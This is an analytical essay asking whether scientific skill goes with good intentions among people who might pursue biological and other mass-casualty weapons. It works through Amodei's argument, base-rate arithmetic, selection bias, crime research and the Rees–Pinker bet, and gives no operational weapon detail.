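# Scientific skill and malicious intent among people who pursue dangerous technologies

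## The claim that able people rarely want to cause mass harm

Some technologies allow a few people to harm a very large number. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons are the usual examples, and advanced hacking tools may be another. Attacks of this kind are rare. *Going Viral* (2022), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, counted 38 events involving biological weapons among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. A common explanation is that people able to carry out such an attack seldom want to, and that those who do want to usually lack the ability. Much thinking about the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from this explanation, because if an AI model supplied the missing skill, only a lack of motive would prevent an attack.

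The ability–motive correlation is the statistical relation between being able to cause mass harm and wanting to. The claim that able people rarely want to cause mass harm is usually taken to mean that this correlation is negative, so that scientific skill tends to go with good intentions. It is harder than it seems to determine whether the correlation is negative, and in which groups of people.

### Amodei's argument and its ancestry

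The best-known recent version of the claim is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, so individuals pose a limited danger as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably cannot release a plague. He adds that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable and disciplined character, and a lot to lose. Such a person would need pure malice, an intense grievance or some instability to want mass death.

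He acknowledges exceptions, and thinks they become famous because they are so unusual. He names Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

He argues that AI will break the correlation. A powerful model could guide a malicious person of average ability through work that now takes years of training, so the loner would have the virologist's capability without the virologist's reasons for restraint. He adds that AI might also help experts do more damage. He treats states separately, replies in a footnote to the evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated, and concedes that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project lasting months.

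Amodei took the heading for this part of his essay, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from *Why the future doesn't need us*, which Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, and warned that their products could copy themselves. He called this prospect "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would empower "extreme individuals".

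Joy had been reading Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Kaczynski's writing reminded him of a novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, releases a plague in revenge. Joy did not claim that skilled people mean well. He wrote, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." If that is right, the public was safer because of the subject Kaczynski happened to study, and his training did nothing to improve his intentions.

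In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Tucker (2008), a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, gave an early statement of the negative correlation between scientific skill and intent to cause mass harm. He observed that scientists and engineers tend to be sceptics and are not usually attracted to cults and extremist groups. But Aum, an exception, had recruited university-trained chemists and biologists, which suggested to him that clever but alienated people may follow a charismatic leader who offers them meaning and belonging. He added that a scientist's motive might also be a grudge against a former employer or an ex-lover.

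More recent writers often describe a small overlap between two groups, people able to cause mass harm and people who want to. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a proposal for safety rules that take effect once a model reaches a given capability, wrote that few people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon and that the overlap with people who would want to is "even smaller". Karnofsky discloses there that he is married to Anthropic's president. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of analysing AI risk, describes "little to no overlap" between those with the know-how and those with the wish.

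Two rare traits seldom occur in the same person even when they are unrelated, so a tiny overlap between ability and malicious intent is not enough to show that able people are less likely to want mass harm. Suppose that in a population of *N* people, a share *a* could carry out a mass-casualty attack and a share *w* would want to. Let *r* be the share of able people who would want to, divided by *w*. The expected number of people with both traits is then *N* × *a* × *w* × *r*. If *r* is 1, ability and motive are unrelated, and if it is below 1, able people are less likely than average to want such an attack.

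In an invented population of 100 million people, one in 10,000 is able to cause mass harm and one in a million is willing. If able people are as inclined as average (*r* = 1), the expected number who are both able and willing is 0.01. It is 0.001 if they are ten times less inclined and 0.1 if they are ten times more inclined. In all three cases, an observer would see almost no attacks, and about 100 people would be willing but nearly all would lack the skill. An AI system that made everyone able would raise the number who are both to about 100.

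Amodei's warning about AI requires only that skill be scarce, not that it be negatively correlated with malicious intent. The sign of the correlation matters when inferring people's intentions from their credentials. For example, a developer that opens its strongest biology model to trained biologists because it thinks they have better intentions than other people is relying on a negative correlation.

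### Skill, intent and technology

Scientific sophistication means the training, practical skill and resources that a person or organisation can apply to a technical goal. A person's sophistication need not match their organisation's. Shoko Asahara, who led Aum Shinrikyo, had no scientific training, but the cult had chemists and biologists. Amodei's footnote confuses the two by describing Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, as the leader of Aum. Endo was a scientist working under Asahara. Judging the cult by its leader's education would have badly underrated its scientific sophistication.

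Sophistication also has parts that vary separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes possible attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication (skill in handling AI models), prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time. For knowledge of the field, it draws on a scale by the weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Novices have a general education. Sub-experts have advanced theory and a discipline of their own but no practical experience of weapons development. Experts have both the theory and the practical experience. Most people with a doctorate in biology would be sub-experts at best on this scale, so the degree is a loose measure of the ability that Amodei has in mind.

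Sub-experts differ from experts largely in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and can hardly learn from written instructions. Tucker, following Kathleen Vogel, distinguishes personal tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill of someone who has worked with the materials and equipment, from communal tacit knowledge, which comes from working closely with specialists in other disciplines. The communal kind is a particular obstacle for a talented person working alone, who can't gain it through private practice.

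Benign intent means having no aim of causing serious unlawful harm to others. It is judged by what the actor sets out to do, whatever the actor calls it. According to Joy, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the first atomic bomb, was driven by fear that Hitler might obtain one. When Germany surrendered in May 1945 and some physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, Oppenheimer argued for continuing. In August two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many of the physicists were horrified. Few people would class them with the Unabomber, yet no lone attacker has caused nearly as much harm as their work made possible. A scientist can sincerely believe that a weapon is for defence and still hand it to a government with other plans, so the intent of the person and the intent of the organisation have to be judged separately.

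A dangerous technology is one that a small number of people could use to harm very many, but someone who uses it may want to do far less. As the Combating Terrorism Center's analysts point out, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon used a biological agent in 1984 to keep people from voting in a local election. Counting everyone who has pursued biological weapons would therefore overstate how many people wanted mass death.

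### Who the actors are, and what AI could add

Five types of actor come up repeatedly. States can run weapons programmes with budgets, laboratories and official secrecy. Organised groups range from small cells to cults and terrorist organisations; the largest on Zhang's scale have a hundred members or more and keep their knowledge when individuals leave. Lone actors plan and carry out attacks by themselves. Insiders misuse access that an institution legitimately gave them. Criminals mostly want money and matter chiefly in hacking. The types overlap, since an insider often works alone. The Combating Terrorism Center's analysts put the "rogue scientist" in a separate category from other lone actors, because a highly knowledgeable person with hardly any support fits badly with either ordinary loners or groups.

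Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers estimate it by having people attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with a model and others with only the internet. In one trial with 153 novices, described in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, only 5 to 7 per cent of either group completed three core laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 models did not significantly help, and tacit knowledge was still a barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of such studies, finds much stronger evidence of uplift for work done at a computer than for work done by hand. It also argues that evaluators should measure uplift separately for each kind of user, because a lone actor, a group that can pool skills, an insider who is already past the checks and a well-equipped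 state would each gain something different.

### Four claims that pass for one

The statement that able people rarely want to cause mass harm can mean at least four things:

- (a) In the whole population, skilled people are less often malicious than unskilled people.
- (b) Among people who already intend violence, skilled people are rarer.
- (c) Among people who pursue dangerous technologies, the more skilled mean better.
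- (d) Skilled organisations mean better than unskilled ones.

Amodei's portrait of the virologist with a career to lose is an argument for claim (a), about the whole population. Testing that claim requires comparing the rate of malice among skilled people with the rate among everybody else, but people usually offer only one of these rates. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. That is good evidence that malice is rare among biologists, but it does not show that malice is rarer among them than among other people, who also very rarely carry out biological attacks. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a rival explanation, unrelated to training, as "People Don't Do Things": the few who seriously try to cause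 mass harm are mostly bad at it. He takes little comfort from this, since a single success could be catastrophic. Crime records broken down by education would come closer to a test, though they cover violence of every kind and reveal little about the wish to kill thousands.

Claim (b), about people who already intend violence, can be read in two ways. It may mean that skilled people make up a smaller share of the violent than of the general population. If "malicious" and "intending violence" describe the same people, this is equivalent to claim (a). Or it may mean only that most violent people are unskilled, which is almost certain to be true, since most people could not build a weapon of mass destruction. The fear of AI-assisted loners requires only the second reading. The relevant evidence is how the education and occupations of known extremists compare with those of the populations they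 came from. This evidence may be skewed, because extremists usually become known by being caught or by succeeding, and skill affects the chances of both.

Claim (c) is about people who pursue dangerous technologies, a completely different comparison group that includes vaccine researchers, biodefence staff, state weapons scientists and cultists. Most highly skilled people who handle dangerous pathogens do it as a legitimate job, so the claim could be true for that reason alone and still be useless for judging a skilled stranger who works outside any institution. The relevant evidence is the record of who sought such technologies and what they meant to do with them, including what AI companies learn about their users. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News'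 *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A wire report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), referred to "bad actors". The scientists were clearly skilled, but work that *could* support a weapon may have had another purpose, so the case counts against the claim only if their aims were harmful. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices, which is compatible with claim (c) because a rare malicious expert may be more dangerous than many malicious beginners.

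Testing claim (d), about organisations, requires comparing what the most capable states and groups tried to do with what the least capable tried to do. Such cases are few, and an organisation's skill and its aims can come from different people. The Combating Terrorism Center's analysts treat intent as depending mainly on ideology and capability mainly on organisational structure, though they warn that the two are not independent. They also judge that apocalyptic cults probably have the strongest interest in the most sophisticated biological weapons. A cult leader can supply the purpose while a few recruits supply the laboratory skill. Claim (a) could therefore hold for scientists in general while claim (d) failed, since an organisation needs only a handful of scientists who will work for it, and they need not be typical.

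## What the numbers can and cannot show

### Able and willing people, group by group

The earlier formula used a single ratio, *r*, for the whole relation between ability and malice. Splitting the population into groups by skill gives a version that is easier to fill with evidence:

expected number of capable and malicious people = the sum, over all groups, of (group size × share malicious × share capable)

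The formula assumes that malicious members of a group are as capable as the rest. This assumption is reasonable for a narrow group such as practising virologists, but poor for university graduates, whose skills vary widely.

Take an invented population of 100 million unskilled people, one in a million of them malicious, and 100,000 skilled people, one in 10 million of them malicious. All the skilled people could carry out a mass-casualty attack, and none of the unskilled could. The population then contains 100 malicious unskilled people, who lack the means, and on average 0.01 malicious skilled people. Now suppose that an AI tool makes 1 per cent of the malicious unskilled people capable. That adds one person, so the expected number of people who are both capable and malicious rises about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.01. The rise looks very different under other assumptions about the skilled:

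| Malice among the skilled, compared with the unskilled | Capable and malicious people before the tool | After the tool | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer | 0.01 | 1.01 | about 100-fold |
| Equally common | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| Ten times more common | 1 | 2 | 2-fold |

The tool adds one dangerous person in every row, but the stronger the negative correlation, the larger that increase is relative to the existing danger, and the less useful the historical record is as a guide. In the first row, a regulator reviewing decades without an attack would see how 100,000 unusually well-meaning people behaved, and would learn nothing about the 100 malicious people who lacked the skill.

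Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, put real-world estimates into a formula of this kind for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The report considers lone actors who might try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It divides the people with enough money to try into three groups:

| Group | People worldwide | Share able to produce a virus | Would try in a given year, per million |
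|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Multiplying along the rows gives 0.009 capable and willing people a year in the first group, 0.006 in the second and 0.002 in the third. Biologists with doctorates make up about half the total, although they are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people considered. After accounting for attackers who fail outside the laboratory and releases that never spread, Righetti estimates a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

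In a scenario with strong AI assistance, the shares able to produce a virus rise to 40, 11 and 1 per cent, and people in the two less skilled groups become twice as likely to try. The biologists' part of the total falls to about a tenth, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1 per cent. Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, gave somewhat lower figures of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. They gave these figures while reviewing Righetti's report, so their rough agreement with it is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

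Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are 30 times more likely to try to make a virus than people in the least skilled group, while Amodei expects skilled people to be less inclined to mass killing. Both can be right, because Righetti's figure covers only attempts to make a virus. An untrained person who wants to kill many people will probably choose a gun, and so counts in this model as someone who does not try. The figure is also largely a judgement. Righetti rates the evidence on motive as low, notes that experts disagree, and suggests that national security agencies may hold private data.

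### Why successful attackers look skilled

Counting the attackers themselves might seem a better way to settle the matter. But attackers who succeed are not a random sample of the people who would like to, and this produces a selection effect, a distortion that comes from the way cases reach the observer. To see its size, make the invented population 100 times larger, which avoids fractions of a person, and sort it by skill and malice:

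| | Skilled | Unskilled |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 10,000 |
| Not malicious | 9,999,999 | 9,999,990,000 |

Malice is ten times rarer among the skilled, but only skilled people can succeed, so the one successful attacker comes from the top-left cell. A researcher who studied only successful attackers would find that all of them were skilled, compared with one person in 1,000 in the population, and might conclude that skilled people are more likely to be malicious. To see that they are less likely to be, the researcher would also need the other three cells, especially the 10,000 malicious people who never managed an attack.

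Amodei's footnote on well-educated terrorists relies on the argument that difficult attacks require educated attackers. This is sound for attacks that are hard to carry out, but most terrorist attacks are much easier than releasing a plague, and a shooting or a stabbing needs no degree. If the people who commit simple attacks are also better educated than their neighbours, difficulty cannot be the reason, and the argument explains only part of the evidence on extremists' education.

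Amodei's footnote also contains a testable prediction. Where ability is no barrier, he expects people with the motive and less ability to attack, as they already do in school shootings. If ability and motive are negatively correlated, the perpetrators of low-skill mass killings should be less educated than the public. The Violence Project's *Research Database*, a record of US public mass shootings since 1966, reports that 64 per cent of shooters had at least completed high school. About nine in ten American adults have done so today, which fits the prediction. But the shooters include boys of 14 and 15 who were too young to have finished, and in the mid-1960s only about half of American adults had. Working with a pathogen also takes far more skill than finishing high school. The figure mildly supports Amodei at the bottom of the educational scale but is not evidence about scientists.

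The selection effect weakens as attacks become easier. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological release as a chain of independent steps, attempted by a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. It concludes that if a release happens, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

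Who succeeds can depend on how many steps an attack takes, as an invented example shows. A strong actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 50 per cent chance, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. In a ten-step attack, the strong actor succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the weak actor about once in 1,000 attempts, so nearly four in five successes belong to strong actors. In a two-step attack, the chances are 81 and 25 per cent, and weak actors account for about 97 per cent of the successes. The actors' intentions are the same in both cases. An AI system that did several steps for its users could change the typical attacker in the same way, and a profile based on past attackers would then describe the wrong people.

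### Offenders who escape notice

Amodei observes that able attackers tend to be hard to catch and that their attacks sometimes go unsolved for decades. Kaczynski, for example, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. This weakens Amodei's claim that skilled attackers are rare, because if they are good at hiding, some of their crimes have not been traced to them and any count of skilled offenders is too low.

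This detection bias works against the selection effect, and which one is stronger depends on the list a researcher uses. A list of successful mass-casualty attacks will over-represent skilled people, because the unskilled failed. A list of people convicted of plotting such attacks may over-represent unskilled people, because clumsy plotters are easier to arrest. Neither list shows how common malice is among skilled people.

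The bias is probably small for attacks that kill many people, which are hard to overlook even when the search for a culprit takes years. It could be much larger for thefts, abandoned plans and small poisonings. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of Swiss life scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. One participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse of biological material, and another had declined an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse. Incidents like these would seldom enter a database of attacks. However, they are only suspicions, and most participants thought the risk very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats.

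Correcting for the bias requires a good estimate of the chance of detection, which nobody has. The true number of cases is the known number divided by that chance, so if the authorities identify one skilled offender in five, the true number is five times the recorded one.

### One case in six million person-years

Transformer's reassurance that there are many biologists and hardly any attacks can be expressed as a rate. American universities awarded 9,797 research doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2024, including 1,092 in microbiology and immunology, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients*. Since 2001, investigators have attributed one fatal biological attack in the United States, the 2001 anthrax letters, to a person with such a degree.

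Person-years, the number of people multiplied by the number of years, are a better denominator than the yearly number of graduates, because a biologist can misuse the training for decades. If 200,000 such people lived in the United States throughout the past 25 years, the total is 5 million person-years, and one case gives a rate of 0.2 per million people per year.

A single case is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. Statisticians usually treat such attacks as independent random events and look for the averages that would make a count of one surprising. If the average were 0.025 attacks per 25 years, the chance of seeing any attack would be 2.5 per cent. If it were 5.57, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5 per cent. Dividing both averages by 5 million person-years gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 cases per million people a year, a more than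 200-fold range.

The assumed 200,000 was close. The agency's *U.S. residing doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* gives 274,850 people with doctorates in the biological, agricultural and environmental life sciences in 2023. Without agricultural and food sciences (21,150) and natural resources and conservation (11,450), the total is 242,250. The next table applies the 2023 numbers to all 25 years for this group, a narrower one and a broader one.

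| People with a US doctorate in | Number in 2023 | Person-years | Cases per million a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiological sciences | 18,800 | 0.47 million | 2.1 | 0.05 to 12 |
| Biology as a whole | 242,250 | 6.1 million | 0.17 | 0.004 to 0.9 |
| Any science, engineering or health field | 1,058,950 | 26.5 million | 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.2 |

The middle row slightly understates the rate because the number of biologists has grown. There were about 142,000 in 2003, counted in slightly different categories, and averaging the two years brings the estimate back to 0.21. The choice of group affects the rate far more. Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case, belonged to all three groups, and the rate for microbiologists is more than 50 times the rate for doctorate holders in general. Microbiologists are the natural group for studying who could have prepared the letters, but the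 broadest group is at least as good for studying whether a scientific education makes people safer.

The starting date matters too. A count that begins in 2001 begins with the attack itself, which pushes the rate up. Starting a year later gives no cases at all in about 5.8 million person-years, and the rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.5 per million a year. (When nothing has happened, three divided by the number of person-years gives a rough upper limit at 95 per cent confidence.)

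Even a precise rate of attacks would not measure how common malicious intent is, because an attack also requires ability, opportunity and persistence. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and that this makes it very hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

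### Scientists and mass shooters

Mass shootings are a useful comparison for judging whether 0.17 per million is high or low. They require no scientific skill, so the number of shooters is closer to the number of people with the motive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, identified 298 people who each carried out an indiscriminate public shooting with at least three deaths in the United States between 1966 and 2024, about five a year. Its estimate of the yearly risk of dying in one, 1 in 9.1 million, implies an average population of about 267 million, some 200 million of them adults. The rate is then about 0.025 shooters per million adults a year. The Violence Project, which requires at least four deaths, lists 25 shootings between the end of March 2021 and the beginning of August 2025, or roughly 0.02 per million adults a year.

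The one known case is too little evidence to show whether biologists with doctorates are much safer or much more dangerous than the public. It suggests that they are about seven times as likely to carry out a fatal biological attack as an ordinary adult is to carry out a mass shooting, but the interval for biologists runs from one-sixth of the shooters' rate to 37 times that rate.

Mass shootings are only a rough comparison. Mailing a pathogen and opening fire in a crowd are different acts that may appeal to different people, and the number of mass shootings depends on the definition used. The Violence Project counts 202 from 1966 to 2025. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Shooting Factsheet*, which covers attacks with several victims, injured or killed, counts 509 over the same years. The FBI uses a still broader category, "active shooter incidents", and recorded 24 in 2024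 and 34 in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a summary from a security network for water utilities. Thirty-four incidents a year is about 0.13 per million adults, which is close to the rate for the biologists.

A long-term average also understates the recent rate of mass shootings. The National Institute of Justice's *Public Mass Shootings* (2022) describes an earlier version of The Violence Project's data, in which more than half of the 167 shootings took place after 2000. The researchers urged caution about trends in events this rare.

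Counts of biological attacks also leave out highly trained scientists who kill by other means. For example, Amy Bishop, a Harvard-educated biologist, shot dead three fellow professors in Alabama in 2010 (Los Angeles Times, *Alabama ex-professor Amy Bishop gets life for killing 3 colleagues*, 2012). Her three killings meet the Cato Institute's threshold but not The Violence Project's.

If biologists with doctorates committed mass shootings at the same rate as other adults, the expected number of such shooters over 25 years would be about 0.15, and the chance of at least one would be about one in seven. Her case is therefore mildly surprising, but it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests because it was considered only because it was famous. A fair test would check the education of every mass shooter, but it would still have too few cases. Fewer than one American adult in 1,000 has a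 biology doctorate, so a list of some 200 shooters would probably include none even if biologists were as violent as everyone else.

Waiting for more data would not help much. To show from the record of biological attacks alone that biologists commit such attacks less often than the public commits mass shootings, researchers would need about 120 million person-years without an attack by a biologist. With 242,250 biologists, that would take about 500 years.

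## Why skill might keep people from violence

Attacks by scientists are too rare to show whether scientists are safer than other people. But ordinary crime is common, and researchers have studied how it varies with intelligence and schooling. Their results can be used to test some of the reasons to expect few people to be both skilled and malicious. Skilled people may be less violent by character, or may have more to lose. Long training may screen out dangerous people, and a powerful technology may require helpers, who can refuse.

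### Ability and character

Sweden once required almost every young man to take an intelligence test for military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime...*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for non-sexual violence up to 2009. The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Among the men the researchers could compare with a brother, those with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with one averaged 3.8. The share of men with a violent conviction fell with each step up the scale.

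The researchers estimated the effect at −0.19 per point in a probit model, which converts a score into a probability. Since 6.6 per cent of full brothers had a violent conviction, this means roughly 5.7 per cent of men with a score of 5 would have one, compared with 2.5 per cent of men with a score of 7.

Intelligence may look protective only because clever men tend to come from calmer or richer homes. Comparing full brothers, who share a home and parents, reduced the effect to −0.10. On that figure, the man with a score of 7 would have a risk of about 3.7 per cent. Errors in the test scores explain some of the reduction, because they matter more when the men compared are similar, but alone they would probably have reduced the effect only to between −0.14 and −0.17. Family background therefore seems to account for part of the link, though less than half. The comparison can't rule out the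 influence of traits such as impulsivity, which brothers share to about the same degree as intelligence. Frisell and colleagues also think less able offenders are probably easier to identify and convict, which would exaggerate the link.

Even at face value, the filter is imperfect. In the model, men with the top score of 9 have a risk of about 1 per cent, about a sixth of the risk at the average score. Most of these offences, such as assaults and threats, also have little in common with a mass killing that takes months to prepare.

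Personality may be a better guide to who would want such a killing. Psychologists call three traits the "dark triad": psychopathy (callousness, often with impulsive and antisocial behaviour), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of other people) and narcissism (a sense of superiority and a wish to dominate). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between any of the three and intelligence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies and found a correlation with intelligence of −0.075 for psychopathy and about zero for the other two. The negative correlation came from the impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side of psychopathy. The manipulative side, which would presumably be more useful to someone planning a long, secret project, showed no such link.

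Some data suggest a stronger link. When Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation for psychopathy was −0.32. The website Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research and tests, found correlations with IQ of −0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism in a sample of 701 people.

Correlations of this size can matter more than they seem to, because mass killers presumably come from the extremes. Suppose that a trait and intelligence both follow a bell curve, and that only one person in 740 has a dangerous level of the trait. Among people in the top 2 or 3 per cent for intelligence, a correlation of −0.075 would make that level about 45 per cent rarer than in the general population, and −0.24 would make it about ten times rarer. A correlation of zero, as for Machiavellianism, would make no difference. No one has checked whether the bell curve holds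 at such extremes, or which trait matters most for mass killing.

Evidence that more intelligent people are kinder is inconsistent. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, but −0.07 between compassion and fluid ability, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. It reports no correlation between aggression and general ability.

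### Having more to lose

The economist Lance Lochner reports in *Education and crime* that 75 per cent of inmates in US state prisons and 59 per cent of those in federal prisons had no high school diploma in 1997. This does not by itself show that schooling prevents crime, since people who leave school early may differ from others in ways that also lead to crime.

*The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2004) used changes in American states' compulsory schooling laws to separate the effect of schooling from that of character. The changes kept some teenagers in school who would otherwise have left, whatever their character. An extra year of schooling cut the chance of being in prison by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.37 points for Black men. Arrests fell too, with some of the largest effects for murder and assault. People's own reports of their offences showed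 that schooling had changed their behaviour, not just made them better at avoiding arrest. The crime prevented by a man's high school graduation was worth 14 to 26 per cent of what he himself gained from graduating.

One explanation that Lochner and Moretti offer is that schooling raises what people can earn from honest work, so they have more to lose by committing crimes. This is the economic version of Amodei's point about the virologist with a promising career. But the schooling laws they studied affected teenagers on the verge of leaving school, so the results do not show whether a doctorate reduces crime any further than a bachelor's degree does.

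The argument also depends on how much the offender expects to lose. The expected loss from a crime is roughly the chance of capture multiplied by what capture would take away. Skill can lower the chance of capture while raising what the offender would lose. A scientist with $2 million in future earnings who puts the chance of capture at 5 per cent has an expected loss of $100,000. A labourer with $400,000 in future earnings who puts it at 50 per cent has an expected loss of $200,000, despite having less to lose. Someone who expects to die in the attack has no future earnings to protect, and someone whose career has already collapsed has almost none.

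For some crimes, schooling raises the potential rewards as well as what offenders stand to lose. An accountant can embezzle far more than a shoplifter can steal. Lochner's *Education, Work, and Crime* (2004) includes this effect in an economic model, which predicts that educated people will commit fewer street crimes but that white-collar crimes such as fraud will decline less with education, or even increase. American survey and arrest data broadly supported these predictions. A biological attack is violent, like an assault, but it requires training and access, like embezzlement. Evidence about street violence may therefore understate the risk that scientists pose.

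### Years of training

A doctorate in a laboratory science takes years of repetitive work, frequent failure and delayed reward. Many people who want to hurt others would not finish one, particularly if they are impulsive. Selecting for intelligence alone would not exclude impulsive people, because general mental ability is almost unrelated to self-control (Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.01).

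Scientific training selects for discipline, which makes malice rarer among trained people only if malicious people are less disciplined than others. Suppose that one in ten malicious people could finish a doctorate, compared with three in ten of everyone else. Malice would be about a third as common among people with doctorates as in the general population, even though the training had improved nobody's intentions. The malicious people who finished would be the patient ones, who are the most dangerous.

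Trainees also work among supervisors and colleagues, who may notice threats, strange requests or missing materials. But a student with no violent plans shows no warning signs. A grievance may develop 20 years later, when the person already has the skill and access to a laboratory. Ivins was already an established researcher at the time of the anthrax letters. Supervision can still help at that stage if the institution watches its senior staff closely, but it does not cover people who have left.

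### Helpers who might refuse

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (2012), argues that a person working alone today can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. Weapons experts told him that a single fighter could kill several hundred people, and he found no case of one person killing more than that. Larger death tolls required more people. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 150 people each. The atomic bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project that built them employed 130,000. In Kelly's view, the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to build and run, and the more of them will resist using it to kill. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has taken up the argument.

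This filter could be strong when a plot needs many helpers. If each helper independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or informing the police, a plot with 20 helpers has a 12 per cent chance of meeting no resistance (0.9^20). That chance rises to about 80 per cent if each helper has only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, or if the plot needs only two helpers. Kelly's argument is therefore weak wherever a leader, such as the head of a cult or state, can choose willing recruits, hide the purpose of the work or persuade people that it is right. The Manhattan Project is a difficult case for his argument because tens of thousands of people cooperated on a weapon of mass destruction.

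The ratio of deaths to participants also does not account for contagion. A bomb kills only the people within its reach, but an infectious agent can spread without further help from whoever released it. Kelly replies that the science is very hard, that a lone scientist could hardly test such a weapon, and that seeking the necessary money and colleagues would provoke resistance. These are present difficulties, and the astronomer Martin Rees doubts that they will last.

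### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees expected thousands or even millions of people to have the necessary ability by then. He worried about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses, and thought regulation would work no better than the drug laws. Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400.

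*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), published in the *New Statesman*, sets out the two men's disagreement about the risk from engineered pathogens. Pinker multiplies the small share of people who want senseless destruction by the fraction with the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and concludes that even fewer people have both. This calculation treats ability and malice as unrelated, so his case does not need a negative correlation between them. He adds that mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to wreck complicated plots. Rees points out that biotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, uses small-scale equipment with many peaceful purposes. He argues that governments and terrorist groups with specific aims will hesitate to release something whose spread they cannot predict, but that a loner who thinks there are too many people in the world would not,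 and that even one success is too many if the damage spreads globally.

Covid-19 killed enough people to meet the terms of the bet, but Rees could win only if the virus had come from a laboratory. He and Pinker postponed the decision in January 2021. In 2022, by Ridley's account, they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of 11 public health agencies declared by the end of 2024 that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. In December 2024 Pinker wrote in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, that he had won, but added that this "does not resolve the scientific question". He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6.

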